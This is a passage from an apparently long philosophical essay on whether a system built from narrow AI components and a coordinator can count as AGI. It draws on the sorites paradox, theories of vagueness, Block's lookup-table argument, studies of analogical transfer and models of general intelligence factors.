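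The critic would commit this fallacy by arguing that "narrow" marks no difference because nobody can say where narrow systems stop and general ones start. By that reasoning, "bald" would mark no difference either. The argument would also undermine the warning about AGI, which assumes that an AGI differs from a chess program in a way that matters.

The builder can make a similar mistake by refusing to let anyone call a system an AGI until somebody names the exact component that made it one. The god Loki does the same thing in a Norse story. He bets his head and loses, and when a dwarf comes to collect it, Loki agrees to give up the head but insists that the dwarf has no right to any of the neck. They cannot agree where one ends and the other begins, so Loki keeps both.

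The critic still has to show that the finished system is an AGI by arguing about its tasks, its unity and its internal structure. If any of those arguments fails, the system could fall short of AGI or be a borderline case.

### Running the series downwards

The same reasoning works in reverse. Suppose that the system at stage 20 is an AGI, and that an AGI with one part removed is always still an AGI. Then the system at stage 19 is an AGI, as is the one at stage 18, and so on down to the chess program alone. Adding parts one at a time led to the opposite conclusion, that no system in the series is an AGI.

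One response is that the word applies to nothing. In 1979 the philosophers Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler took this view of many ordinary words. They accepted the arguments that nothing is a heap and nobody is bald, and rejected the matching arguments that everything is a heap and everybody is bald. Someone who treated "AGI" the same way would say that no machine could ever be an AGI, whatever it could do.

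Unger used the removal of single atoms to argue against his own existence. Another philosopher, A. J. Ayer, replied that if taking one atom away never makes a difference to whether Unger exists, then adding one never does either, and a similar argument would prove that Unger is identical with everything there is. Unger therefore needs a reason to trust the argument in one direction and not the other, and so does anyone who uses it against AGI.

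Another way to run the series downwards is to start with a human being and remove skills. People usually treat human intelligence as the standard example of general intelligence, but a person who cannot play chess is still generally intelligent, and so is one who cannot do algebra or fix a tap. A sceptic can keep removing skills until very few are left, and then say that the person never had any generality, only many skills that evolution selected because they helped people survive. Some critics of the term add that it is circular to define "general" by what humans can do and then use humans as the model of generality. The charge of circularity is stronger than the argument from removing skills, because it does not depend on anyone's failure to find a boundary.

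Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, also rejects the notion of AGI. In *The Myth of AGI*, he argues that the assumptions behind fears of AGI involve three related fallacies. The journal version, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in its title. Vague terms such as "heap" and "bald" still describe real things, so vagueness alone could not establish that AGI is an illusion.

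Even if general intelligence is not a good scientific concept, the term "AGI" can still mean something. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (4 gravitons, 2025) compares an AGI to a word processor, which does certain jobs so well that nobody needs to pay a person to do them by hand. An AGI would do the same for a broader set of tasks. On this account, someone can test the example system at each stage by checking which jobs a company still needs people for. The term would still be vague, because nobody has said how many jobs are enough.

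The empty-notion argument is also a poor defence for the builder, who set out to show that the system lacks the dangers of an AGI. If nothing could ever be an AGI, the fact that this system is not one gives no reason to think it lacks those dangers.

### What theories of vagueness say about the premise

Most philosophers who study the paradox think the argument is flawed, but they disagree about what the flaw is. Three of their theories differ on what happens between the chess program and the finished system.

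Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that people cannot discover. On this view, if the finished system is an AGI, one particular addition made it one, so the tolerance premise is false. Williamson thinks the boundary depends on how speakers are disposed to use the word, and nobody could survey all those dispositions. He also thinks knowledge of this kind needs a margin for error. An engineer can know that the system at stage 11 is not an AGI only if the system at stage 12 is not one either, because she cannot reliably tell such similar cases apart. A builder who wants to stop short of AGI, and to know it, therefore has to stop at least one stage before the last non-AGI stage.

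Opponents ask what could fix the boundary if speakers are equally reluctant to call a system an AGI and to deny that it is one. Williamson answers that a sentence is false whenever it is not true, so in an evenly balanced case the sentence "this system is an AGI" is false. That favors the builder. But speakers might be just as evenly balanced about "this system is narrow", which would then also be false. Even supporters of epistemicism admit that hidden boundaries are hard to believe in.

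Supervaluationists, among them Kit Fine, think that speakers have never decided exactly what a vague word covers, so there are many acceptable ways to make it exact. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose there are three acceptable exact definitions of "AGI", which require at least 12, 15 and 18 of the components. The system is then definitely not an AGI at stage 11 and definitely is one at stage 18. At stage 15 it meets only two of the three definitions, so the sentence "the system is an AGI" is neither true nor false.

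Under each of the three definitions, there is a first stage at which the system is an AGI. So some single addition makes the difference, and the tolerance premise is false. But the definitions disagree about which addition it is, so it is not true of any particular addition that it makes the difference. Many people find this combination strange. Rosanna Keefe, who defends the theory, says this oddity is worth accepting because the theory does better overall than its rivals.

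Under this theory, whether a system counts as AGI also depends on which definitions are acceptable. Suppose another acceptable definition requires an AGI to learn new skills after its makers have finished it. No part of the example system can do that, so the finished system fails this definition but meets the others, which makes it a borderline case. The builder and the critic would then have to argue about whether that definition is acceptable, which they could not settle by counting components.

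Other philosophers think that truth comes in degrees, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true. Suppose that N(0) has degree 1, that the finished system is fully an AGI so that N(20) has degree 0, and that each addition lowers the degree by 0.05. In the logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, when B is less true than A, the degree of "if A, then B" is

1 − (degree of A − degree of B).

The step from N(0) to N(1) then has degree 1 − (1 − 0.95) = 0.95. The step from N(12) to N(13) has degree 1 − (0.40 − 0.35) = 0.95, and every other step has the same degree. Each step falls 0.05 short of complete truth, and over twenty steps these shortfalls add up to 1, so the builder can start from a complete truth, make twenty claims that are each very nearly true, and reach a complete falsehood. This explains why the premise is so tempting better than the other two theories do.

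Philosophers who use degrees of truth disagree about how to describe the mistake. Some say the argument is valid but its premises are not completely true. Kenton Machina instead counts an argument as valid only if its conclusion is at least as true as its least true premise. The builder's argument fails this test, because its conclusion has degree 0 and every premise has a degree of at least 0.95.

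The main difficulty is justifying the numbers, because giving every system a degree of generality assumes that all systems can be ranked on one line. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes how common this assumption is. Anyone who draws a curve of intelligence growing exponentially over time, for example, needs a single scale of intelligence. The assumption is harmless when one company adds parts in a fixed order, since each system contains everything in the one before it. But there are 184,756 ways to choose ten components out of twenty. A system with translation, law and medicine and one with chess, route planning and price forecasting may differ without either being more general.

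Dividing AI into more levels does not solve the problem. Scientific American reports that researchers at Google DeepMind proposed six levels in 2023, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", but someone could still build a sorites series across the boundary between any two neighbouring levels.

Two further accounts help explain why the builder and the critic classify the same system differently. Diana Raffman studied how people classify the cases in a series one by one. At some point a person switches to the other word, and then also becomes inclined to apply it to several of the cases just before. A builder who has watched the system grow from a chess program might therefore still call it a set of tools at a stage where a user who first met the finished system, and then saw parts removed, would still call it AGI. Delia Graff Fara held that the boundary of a vague word moves with the speaker's interests.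 On her account, an engineer and a hospital could put the boundary of "AGI" in different places because they want different things from the system.

### Why the steps are not alike

A component can add far more to a system that already has many components than to one with few, because most useful tasks need several skills at once. The Osaka shipment, for example, needed route planning, drafting and translation. The sum with twenty equal losses leaves this out by counting components like grains of wheat, each of which adds about as much to the heap as any other.

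A small model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that there are twenty skills and that each component supplies one of them. Each task needs five different skills, and every possible set of five is one task. The coordinator is perfect, so the system can do a task whenever it has all five of the skills. Write C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r things from n. There are C(20, 5) = 15,504 tasks in all, and a system with m components can do this share of them:

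C(m, 5) / C(20, 5)

| Components | Tasks the system can do | Share of all tasks | Tasks added by the latest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | less than 0.01% | 1 |
| 10 | 252 | 1.6% | 126 |
| 15 | 3,003 | 19% | 1,001 |
| 18 | 8,568 | 55% | 2,380 |
| 19 | 11,628 | 75% | 3,060 |
| 20 | 15,504 | 100% | 3,876 |

With half of its components, the system can do fewer than one task in fifty. The last component adds a quarter of all the tasks, whichever component it is, because each skill is needed for a quarter of them. The chess program contributes to as many tasks as the translator does, but it adds none at the start because every task that needs chess also needs four skills that the system does not have yet.

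The commenter who gave the guitar-module reply in the LessWrong thread was right that skill at driving does not make a conversation module any easier to write. In the model, too, the builder has to make each component from scratch, but the twentieth is worth much more than the fifth, even if both take the same amount of work. A company that judged the next component by what the last few had added would consistently underestimate its value.

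Finding a boundary in these figures requires a definition of AGI. If an AGI must do at least half of the tasks, the eighteenth component creates one, because it raises the share of tasks the system can do from 40% to 55%. If an AGI must do all of them, the twentieth component creates one. Under either definition, the tolerance premise is false at an identifiable step.

Some people do use the stricter definition. *AGI is Here* argued that the leading AI systems of February 2026 were a "minimum viable AGI", general enough to deserve the label despite their gaps. A commenter objected that the term exists to contrast with narrow AI, which does some things as well as a human and not others. By this commenter's standard, a system is narrow if there is even one computer task that a typical human can do and it cannot. Another commenter replied that people would always find a few exceptions that seemed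 unimportant, and would be tempted to call the system mostly an AGI anyway. The model gives the stricter commenter some support, since a system that lacks only one skill out of twenty still fails at a quarter of the tasks.

The model also improves the degree theory's numbers. Let the degree of "not an AGI" be the share of tasks that the system cannot do. If each task needed only one skill, every component would add 5% of the tasks, and every step would have a degree of 0.95 as before. When each task needs five skills, the step from nine components to ten has a degree of about 0.99, and the step from nineteen to twenty only 0.75. The tolerance premise is therefore almost completely true early in the series, where people naturally test it, and much less true towards the end.

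The model is simpler than any real system. Real tasks are not equally common or equally important, and many need only one skill. Components also lose information when they hand work to one another, so a real coordinator would do worse than these figures. Most importantly, 100% here means every task that can be built from those twenty skills. If human work drew on forty skills and each task still needed five, there would be 658,008 tasks, and the finished system could do 2.4% of them. The builder can fairly ask the critic how anyone knows the list of skills is complete.

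### Additions that could be real breaks

So far, every addition has been one more skill. But some components change how the system uses all its other skills, and the tolerance premise is hard to believe from the start for those components.

The coordinator is the clearest example. In the series above, the company added it first, when there was only a chess program to coordinate. Suppose the company adds it last instead. Until then, it has twenty separate programs, and a person has to carry results between them to complete any of the 15,504 tasks. Adding the perfect coordinator raises the share of tasks that the software can do by itself from zero to 100% in one step. One reader of *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AI's* writes that existential risk is clearly low as long as there is no integration. The post itself points out that the part in charge need not be the smartest,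 just as the manager of an engineering team need not be the best engineer.

If the coordinator makes this much difference, the builder cannot rely only on the twenty programs being narrow and has to show that the coordinator is narrow too.

Shared memory could be another break. No part of the example system learns anything after the company finishes it. Suppose the company adds a store where the coordinator can record what worked on one request and look it up on the next. The translator and the chess program are unchanged, but the system as a whole now improves with use. It can also start a job on Monday and resume it on Thursday, an ability that the share of tasks in the model does not measure.

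People disagree about how much a memory like this achieves. In the discussion of *AGI is Here*, one commenter called continual learning a major gap in the language models of early 2026 and thought that summaries and searchable notes only went so far. Another suspected that a weak form of continual learning had already arrived, through models that update their own notes and skills and work in groups. This commenter guessed that people could freeze the models and improve only the harness, which is the software that manages a model's memory, tools and repeated calls. The resulting system would improve itself crudely, and less well than a human does. If that is right, a system can gain one of the main abilities expected of an AGI while every component stays fixed.

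The company decides what to add and when to stop until it adds a component that builds other components, like the service Drexler proposes. The system can then add the twenty-first component itself when a request calls for it, and the company can no longer describe the system's abilities by listing its parts. The figure of 2.4% for a world of forty skills would then be only a starting point. *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AI's* treats this as the main danger of the modular approach, because a manager that builds new modules might also gain the skill to improve itself. Drexler also accepts, in his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, that AI-enabled AI development could lead to an intelligence explosion, a runaway growth in what AI can do.

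This kind of addition fits the view that AGI is all or nothing. Its supporters compare AGI to Turing-completeness, the property of a set of rules that can run any computer program if it has enough time and memory. A set of rules that falls just short is far more limited, but one extra rule may complete it. They argue that an AGI likewise has a complete set of mental abilities, with which it can work out any other ability it needs. If they are right, the series from the chess program to an AGI could contain a sharp break even though every addition looked small.

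One supporter of the view tentatively suggested a test. Someone invents a board game about as complex as chess and explains the rules, and the system has to play as well as an average person who is also new to the game. The example system would probably fail, since its chess program plays only chess. It might pass if it had a component that builds other components.

A sceptic answered that a system could have this kind of universality and still be feeble. The sceptic thought people could probably build such an AGI out of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model from 2022, by letting it delegate work to copies of itself, but that the result would cost more than it was worth. What a system can do in principle can therefore jump sharply without a sudden change in what it can do at a reasonable cost.

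## Whether inner build matters when the behaviour is the same

The third line of the objection is that general intelligence depends on what a system can do, not on how its makers built it. If so, it does not matter that the example system consists of twenty programs and a coordinator. The best-known argument against this view comes from the philosopher Ned Block. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined a machine that could converse as well as a person, but that nobody should call intelligent after looking inside it.

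### A machine that looks up its replies

Block was responding to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. Judges can be gullible, so he first set a stricter standard, under which a system would count as intelligent if it had the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say to it.

He then described a machine that meets the standard. The number of different conversations people could type in an hour is finite, so in principle a huge team of programmers could list every one in which one party always talks sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write whatever his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random a conversation that begins with it and types the second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine picks a conversation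 that begins with those three sentences and types its fourth.

The machine always has a sensible reply, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun and stored it. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

He supports this with the story of a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, playing black in one game and white in the other. The man uses each grandmaster's moves against the other, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. The man looks like a genius until somebody notices the method.

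The builder might compare the coordinator, which passes chess problems to the chess program and returns the answers, to a man who does the same with grandmasters. But the chess program is part of the assembled system, whereas the grandmasters are not part of the man. If the parts count as one system, the comparison shows at most that the coordinator cannot play chess by itself.

Block also denies that an intelligent system has to work as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with humans, write for human journals and make films that humans enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work very differently from human ones, as if a designer had made different engineering choices. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide that the Martians were therefore not intelligent. Under his doctrine, at least one kind of internal processing does not count as intelligent, but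 others may.

Dividing work among twenty programs is much more like an engineering choice than like looking up stored conversations. So even if Block is right about his machine, the builder still has to explain what is wrong with producing the behaviour this way.

### How large the table would be

Block's machine could not exist in practice. He starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, the number of possible conversations is

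(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, puts the volume of the observable universe at about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, each far smaller than any atom. Even if each one could hold a whole conversation, the list would fill more than 10¹³¹⁴ universes.

A more compact design stores only one reply to each sequence of the judge's remarks. The judge makes 50 of the 100 remarks, so the machine needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ final replies. If each reply took up one tiny volume of space, the universe would have room for the replies to every possible sequence of twelve remarks by the judge, but not thirteen.

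Block knew about this problem and answered that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. One imaginable exception is enough to refute a definition, just as an imaginable four-sided triangle would refute the usual definition of a triangle.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that answer but thinks it barely weakens the test. He contrasts the view that intelligence is like a cold, whose symptoms somebody can fake because the cause is hidden, with the view that it is like fluency in Italian, which nobody can fake through an hour of perfect Italian. He argues that under very weak assumptions about what can physically exist, passing a long enough test shows that a machine is not just a table of stored replies.

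In a later paper, Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long is long enough. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about 5 bits of information, which comes to 16.7 bits a second. Every extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A table that can store S bits lasts for

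t = log₂(S) / 16.7 seconds.

If the table filled the universe and stored one bit in every cubic Planck length, it could cover about 37 seconds of conversation. A universe ten times as old, and so ten times as wide, would add less than one second. A table with a radius of one mile, storing a more realistic trillion bits per cubic centimetre, could cover less than six seconds. Shieber concludes that these times are too short for anything that deserves to be called a Turing test.

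His argument helps the critic because it allows behaviour to count as evidence of something richer than a table, but it does so by inferring what is inside the machine. Block had already considered a definition that requires an intelligent system to give sensible replies without an explosive growth in the search it has to do. He answered that anyone who adds this condition has accepted his doctrine, since the condition concerns inner processing.

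The critic can accept that much and reword line 3 so that general intelligence depends on what a system can do with a feasible amount of storage and computing power. This would exclude Block's machine but not the example system, whose programs run on ordinary computers.

McDermott goes further and questions whether the table would be unintelligent. Programmers often speed up a program by calculating its answers in advance and storing them. If researchers built a working computer model of a mind, an automatic procedure could in principle turn it into a table covering an hour of conversation, without a team of writers. He argues that anyone who would call the model intelligent should call the table intelligent too. He thinks people mistakenly compare a person with the small program that searches the table, when they should consider the table as a whole.

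A defender of Block can reply that the thinking happened while the procedure was filling the table, and that none happens when the machine looks up an answer. Block himself says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had arisen by cosmic accident, because its processing is so elementary. McDermott gives a good reason to distrust the comparison with a toaster, but he does not prove that the table is intelligent. His warning also applies to the example system, since someone who looks only at its coordinator may see a simple dispatcher and miss what the whole system does.

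Block's argument shows that a purely behavioural definition of intelligence has an imaginable exception, but not that any system people could build would be one.

### Tasks that nobody has tested

Inner build matters in a more practical way because nobody ever observes everything a system can do. Two systems may perform the same on every task people have tried and then differ on the next one.

Suppose the hospital tries the example system on 1,000 random requests from last year's records, and it handles them all. A system that failed on 0.3% of such requests would handle all 1,000 only about 5% of the time, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate for requests like last year's is below 0.3%. The test doesn't support any such limit for new kinds of request, so for those the hospital has to rely on what it knows about how the system works.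 An engineer who knows that no component can analyse engine noise can predict without a test that the system will fail to diagnose an engine from a recording.

Some people who think that there is one correct algorithm for general intelligence make a similar point with a comparison from mathematics. They distinguish a system that runs the correct algorithm from one that only approximates it, just as mathematicians distinguish a function from a polynomial that approximates it. For example, near zero the sine of x (with x in radians) is very close to

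x − x³/6 + x⁵/120.

| x | sin x | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4794 | 0.4794 |
| 1 | 0.8415 | 0.8417 |
| 2 | 0.9093 | 0.9333 |
| 3 | 0.1411 | 0.5250 |
| 6 | −0.2794 | 34.8000 |

Testing only values up to 1 would reveal almost no difference, but anyone who could see the formula would know that it must fail for large enough values, because x⁵ grows without limit and a sine never goes above 1.

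On this view, an approximation to general intelligence might need vastly more computing power than the real thing, or be brilliant at some problems and worse than a toddler at others. It might also be unable to move into new fields without guidance from a truly general intelligence. Its proponents concede that such a system could still be dangerous, but they think the distinction matters for prediction. What is known about people helps to forecast the progress of an AI system with the same general abilities, but those forecasts may be badly wrong if the system only approximates them.

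Others doubt that a correct algorithm for general intelligence exists. They suspect that there are a great many ways of thinking, which vary along many dimensions, and that people call some of the results "general". If so, a system assembled from narrow components isn't approximating a correct algorithm. But two systems that behave alike in familiar cases could still behave differently in others, just as two polynomials can agree near zero and diverge further out, whether or not either is meant to approximate the sine.

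An approximation may still come to behave like the real thing, or even build it, if it can find and repair its own errors. Human reasoning is noisy, but people can become almost certain of an answer in mathematics by checking their work. The example system cannot correct itself in this way because none of its parts changes after the company finishes it. An engineer knows this from the design, but could easily miss it in a test made of separate requests.

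Research on OthelloGPT, a small network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, shows how hard it can be to tell what is inside a trained system. Researchers found what looked like a compact internal picture of the board. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that another study described the same thing as a large "bag of heuristics" (many separate rules of thumb). Both descriptions fit a network that usually names a legal move. They imply different results in unusual positions, where a picture of the board should still help but the rules of thumb might not apply.

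Line 3 can therefore stand as a definition if "what a system can do" includes tasks that nobody has tried. People who want to know whether a particular system meets it still have good reason to look inside, but what they find may not reassure the builder. If testers have tried only simple requests, an engineer who examines the coordinator may discover that it can plan far more than anyone has asked it to.

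### Doing more with less

Krakauer and colleagues disagree with line 3 more deeply, because they think how a system solves problems is part of what intelligence is. They separate capability, which is success at tasks, from intelligence, which they describe as doing "more with less". An intelligent system explains a growing number of things with a small set of ideas, while a merely capable system does "more with more", adding a new device for each new problem.

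Their main example is the inverse square law, under which the strength of an effect falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Physicists use it, with small changes, for gravity, electric charge and sound. A calculator, by contrast, contains many efficient procedures for arithmetic but cannot draw an analogy between two of them or alter one to gain a new ability. They write that a gifted mathematician is "clearly not just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators" and is usually rather poor at mental arithmetic.

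Krakauer and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people and monkeys learned two sets of associations between symbols. Both could learn by trial and error, which produced a similar pattern of brain activity in the hippocampus. But the experimenters could also explain the task to the people, who then developed the pattern within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues take this as evidence that understanding a sentence can reorganise a brain quickly, and they wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated this in a large language model.

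The example system looks like an assemblage of calculators, since each new skill needs a new program. But the simple model of twenty skills covered 15,504 tasks by combining the same components in different ways, which is a modest way of doing more with less. This would probably not satisfy Krakauer and colleagues, who want a system to adapt an idea to a new problem, because the example system can only combine its programs as they are.

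The critic can accept their opponents' use of the word "intelligence", since the working definition of AGI concerns the range of tasks a system can do, and the opponents acknowledge that for every elegant method there is a brute-force method that does the same job. The critic can also point out that much of what the opponents value shows up in behaviour. A tester can measure how many examples a system needs, how much energy it uses and whether it can learn a new task from a few words of instruction, and to that extent doing more with less is itself a capability.

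### An archipelago of experts

The philosopher Daniel Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that most human intelligence would fail this standard too. He argues that experts succeed by accumulating an enormous number of patterns useful only in their own field. If people still count as intelligent, he argues, a machine made of millions of specialised modules should count as a general intelligence. He calls such a machine an "archipelago of experts", because each module excels in its own field but is only weakly connected to the others.

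Kilov gives the most direct defence of assembled systems as AGI. He agrees that the parts can be narrow but thinks the whole is still general. This defence would both help and hurt the builder.

He relies heavily on Gick and Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980). Participants were given a problem about a patient with a stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, and a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some participants had first read a story about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. The roads to it were laid with mines that a large force would set off, so he split his army into small groups that arrived by different roads at the same time.

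According to Kilov, when the experimenters presented the story as part of a memory task and did not say it was relevant, only 3 of 15 people produced the solution, and perhaps only one of them had noticed the analogy. In another experiment without a hint, 35% to 43% succeeded. When the experimenters told people to use the story as a hint, everyone solved the problem in one experiment, and 76% gave a complete or partial solution in another.

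These figures come from different experiments, and the 76% includes partial solutions, so the gap between 20% and 76% does not precisely measure how much a hint helps. The 20% is also uncertain because it represents only 3 people out of 15, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 48%. But the general finding does not depend on that one group. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that several studies found unprompted transfer to be much less common between fields that look unalike. They add that beginners in subjects such as statistics and computer programming often use one example as a guide to another.

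Kilov gives many other examples of narrow skill. In one study, college students learned to solve a problem about arranging garden plants and then tried similar problems about band members and cookies. Only 50% to 68% succeeded, even after the researchers told them exactly which numbers matched. Neurologists did poorly at diagnosing heart cases. Radiologists, whose work involves searching images, were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Expertise can even make it harder to adapt to new rules. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, better players struggled more than weaker ones, and expert accountants had more trouble than novices in applying a new tax law.

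Kilov also describes a match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading chess player, and his opponent each used a computer. Kasparov had beaten the same opponent 4–0 in ordinary games a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kilov concludes that Kasparov's superiority came mainly from recognising patterns and calculating quickly, which the computers could now do for both players.

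Kilov thinks that even scientists who seem to find one unifying idea after another may be partly lucky. He says that if 10,000 people each tossed a coin twenty times, about ten would get fifteen or more heads. The correct number is about 200, which strengthens his point, but it does not show that scientific discovery is much like tossing coins.

### Whether poor transfer shows that there is no general ability

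The tumour experiment is weaker evidence for Kilov's view than it first appears. Once the experimenters told them the story was relevant, most people could apply its idea about armies to the problem about rays. They had lacked a prompt to look for it. In the example system, choosing the relevant component is the coordinator's job. The experiment suggests that people do this job poorly when two problems look different, but not that their knowledge sits in parts that cannot work together.

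Kilov replies that noticing and applying an analogy both depend on knowledge of the particular field. He accepts that people sometimes carry ideas across fields, but says they usually do so by adding more knowledge.

That leaves open how people acquire the knowledge. A neurologist who misreads a heart case could have trained as a cardiologist, and most people who never study either subject still learn to read, cook, drive and bargain. Kilov's evidence is mostly about what experts can do after they have specialised, and much less about the ability that let them specialise in one field or another. The AI researcher François Chollet has proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and on that kind of measure a narrow expert can still be a general learner.

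The LessWrong essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* argued that humans are far from being general intelligences and that generality might be very hard to achieve. One commenter replied that people can specialise in hundreds of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, for which evolution never produced a specialised mind. Another thought that the closest thing to a general module might be one that acquires skills. This module would not be intelligent by itself, but it could produce specialised modules for whatever a person practised.

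If that is right, both sides are partly correct about people. People's finished skills may be as narrow as Kilov says, but the process that produces those skills is general. The example system has only the finished skills. Kilov's appeal to consistency therefore supports calling it an AGI only if people's ability to keep learning is not part of why we call them generally intelligent. The appeal is stronger for a system that can add new narrow components itself.

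His comparison also switches between one person and many. He imagines modules for retinal disease, supply chains and legal documents, but no surgeon is an expert in all three. A machine with millions of such modules is more like a society than a single expert, and it could cover more fields than any individual even if it learned nothing new.

How well narrow components work together matters as much as how many there are. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* illustrates this by multiplying made-up scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence to get a system's power. One specialist might score 100, 5 and 5, and another 5, 100 and 5, giving each a power of 2,500. If they combined perfectly, the pair would score 100, 100 and 5, for a power of 50,000. If they were hard to connect, the pair might score only 21, 21 and 5, for a power of 2,205, which is less than either had alone.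 The essay presents this second outcome only as a possibility, and elsewhere treats networks of specialists as the usual picture of dangerous AI.

### Modules and central thought

If human intelligence were made of narrow parts, the builder could hardly argue that a system of narrow parts cannot be general. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language processing are modular, but that some of the mind is not. A module in his sense deals with one kind of input, works quickly and automatically, and has little access to what the rest of the mind knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing in different directions, and one line looks longer. It still looks longer to someone who has just measured both, because that knowledge does not reach the part of the mind that judges length by eye.

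Fodor contrasted these modules with central cognition, which decides what to believe and what to do. He thought central cognition could not be modular, because anything a person knows might be relevant to any question. A fact about botany, for example, may affect an astronomer's theory about the sun.

The twenty programs resemble Fodor's modules, and the coordinator has to fill the role of central cognition. Suppose the customs letter for the Osaka shipment mentions that the samples will travel in dry ice, and the airline on the chosen route does not accept it. The route planner does not receive the letter and the translator has no information about airlines, so the shipment will fail unless the coordinator detects that a detail in one component's work affects another's. A fixed rule about dry ice would solve this case, but the company cannot write a rule for every detail that might matter.

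Fodor's account therefore suggests that the builder has put the hardest part of general intelligence into the coordinator. Some evolutionary psychologists disagree, holding that central thought also consists of modules, each shaped by a problem that human ancestors faced. The tumour experiment also shows that central cognition has limits. Anything a person knows may be relevant in principle, but most of the fifteen people did not use the military story they had just read. A coordinator could miss many such connections and still do no worse than these people did.

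### What a general factor would show

Research on intelligence tests seems to offer more direct evidence of a single general faculty. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He explained this by a general factor, which he called g, that contributes to every test, together with a specific ability for each one. If a and b are the correlations of two tests with g, his theory predicts that the correlation between the tests is

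r = a × b.

Later studies have found the same positive correlations many times. But *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* argues that "g" is a misleading name, because it shows only that human abilities are correlated, not that humans are intelligent in every field. Commenters on the essay compared "g" with athletic ability. A person with an injured leg does badly at nearly every sport and a fit person does well at many, although nobody has a single organ for sport.

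The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations could arise without any general factor. Suppose that the mind has 1,000 small abilities, that each varies from person to person with a variance of 1, and that being good at one says nothing about being good at another. A test score is the sum of the abilities that the test uses. If two tests each draw on a random half of the abilities, each uses 500, and on average they have 250 in common. The shared abilities give the scores a covariance of 250, and the variance of each score is 500, so the correlation is

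r = 250 / √(500 × 500) = 0.5.

People who do well on one test will therefore tend to do well on the other, even though no ability contributes to every test. More generally, if one test uses a proportion p of the abilities and another uses a proportion q, the average correlation is

r = √p × √q.

Thomson's formula has the same form as Spearman's equation. If one test uses 25% of the abilities and another uses 64%, Thomson's model predicts a correlation of √0.25 × √0.64 = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Spearman's theory predicts the same correlation if the tests have correlations of 0.5 and 0.8 with g. Nobody can tell from these correlations alone whether a general faculty exists.

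Later psychologists have suggested other explanations. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities start out separate and become correlated because they help one another develop, as when reading helps a child learn mathematics. The example system's components could not become correlated this way, because none of them develops after the company builds it. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016 that different tests draw on overlapping sets of processes for controlling attention and memory, which would make part of human intelligence rather like a coordinator.

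The same caution applies to AI models. A developer with more data and computing power can improve a model at law, translation and mathematics all at once. Across many models, scores on different tests would therefore tend to rise together, whether or not any model had a general faculty. A general factor describes how test-takers differ from one another, so it doesn't show how any one of them works.

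Thomson's reasoning also applies to assembled systems. Suppose a thousand companies each build a version of the example system, with equally good coordinators but components whose quality varies independently. If two exams each use a random ten of the twenty components, they share five on average, so their scores have an average correlation of 5/10 = 0.5. A psychologist who saw only the scores would find a general factor, even though the systems differ only in their narrow components.

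If the coordinators also vary, and their quality adds a variance of 5 to every exam, the correlation rises to (5 + 5)/(10 + 5), or about 0.67. The psychologist still could not be sure why, because exams that each used two-thirds of the components would give the same correlation even if the coordinators were identical. An engineer could find out by moving the best company's coordinator into another company's system and repeating the exams. If the scores rose in every subject, the builder could no longer describe the coordinator as just another narrow component.

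## When joined components act as one system

Suppose the company gives the hospital its twenty programs without the coordinator, so a clerk arranging the Osaka shipment must carry results from one program to the next. Few people would call these programs one system, let alone an AGI. Once the company adds the coordinator, the same twenty programs, unchanged, produce a schedule and a letter in Japanese.

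Lines 1 and 2 of the objection both depend on what the coordinator adds. Line 1 is the claim that joined components could do every task by which people define AGI, and line 2 is the claim that they count as one system. The skill-coverage calculation, which assumed a perfect coordinator, suggested that coordination could add a great deal. Researchers have since measured how much real systems gain and lose when their parts work together.

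### Marks of a single system

Passing work between components is not enough to make them one system. A telephone exchange routes calls between its subscribers without unifying them. Besides routing work, the coordinator splits the request and combines the answers.

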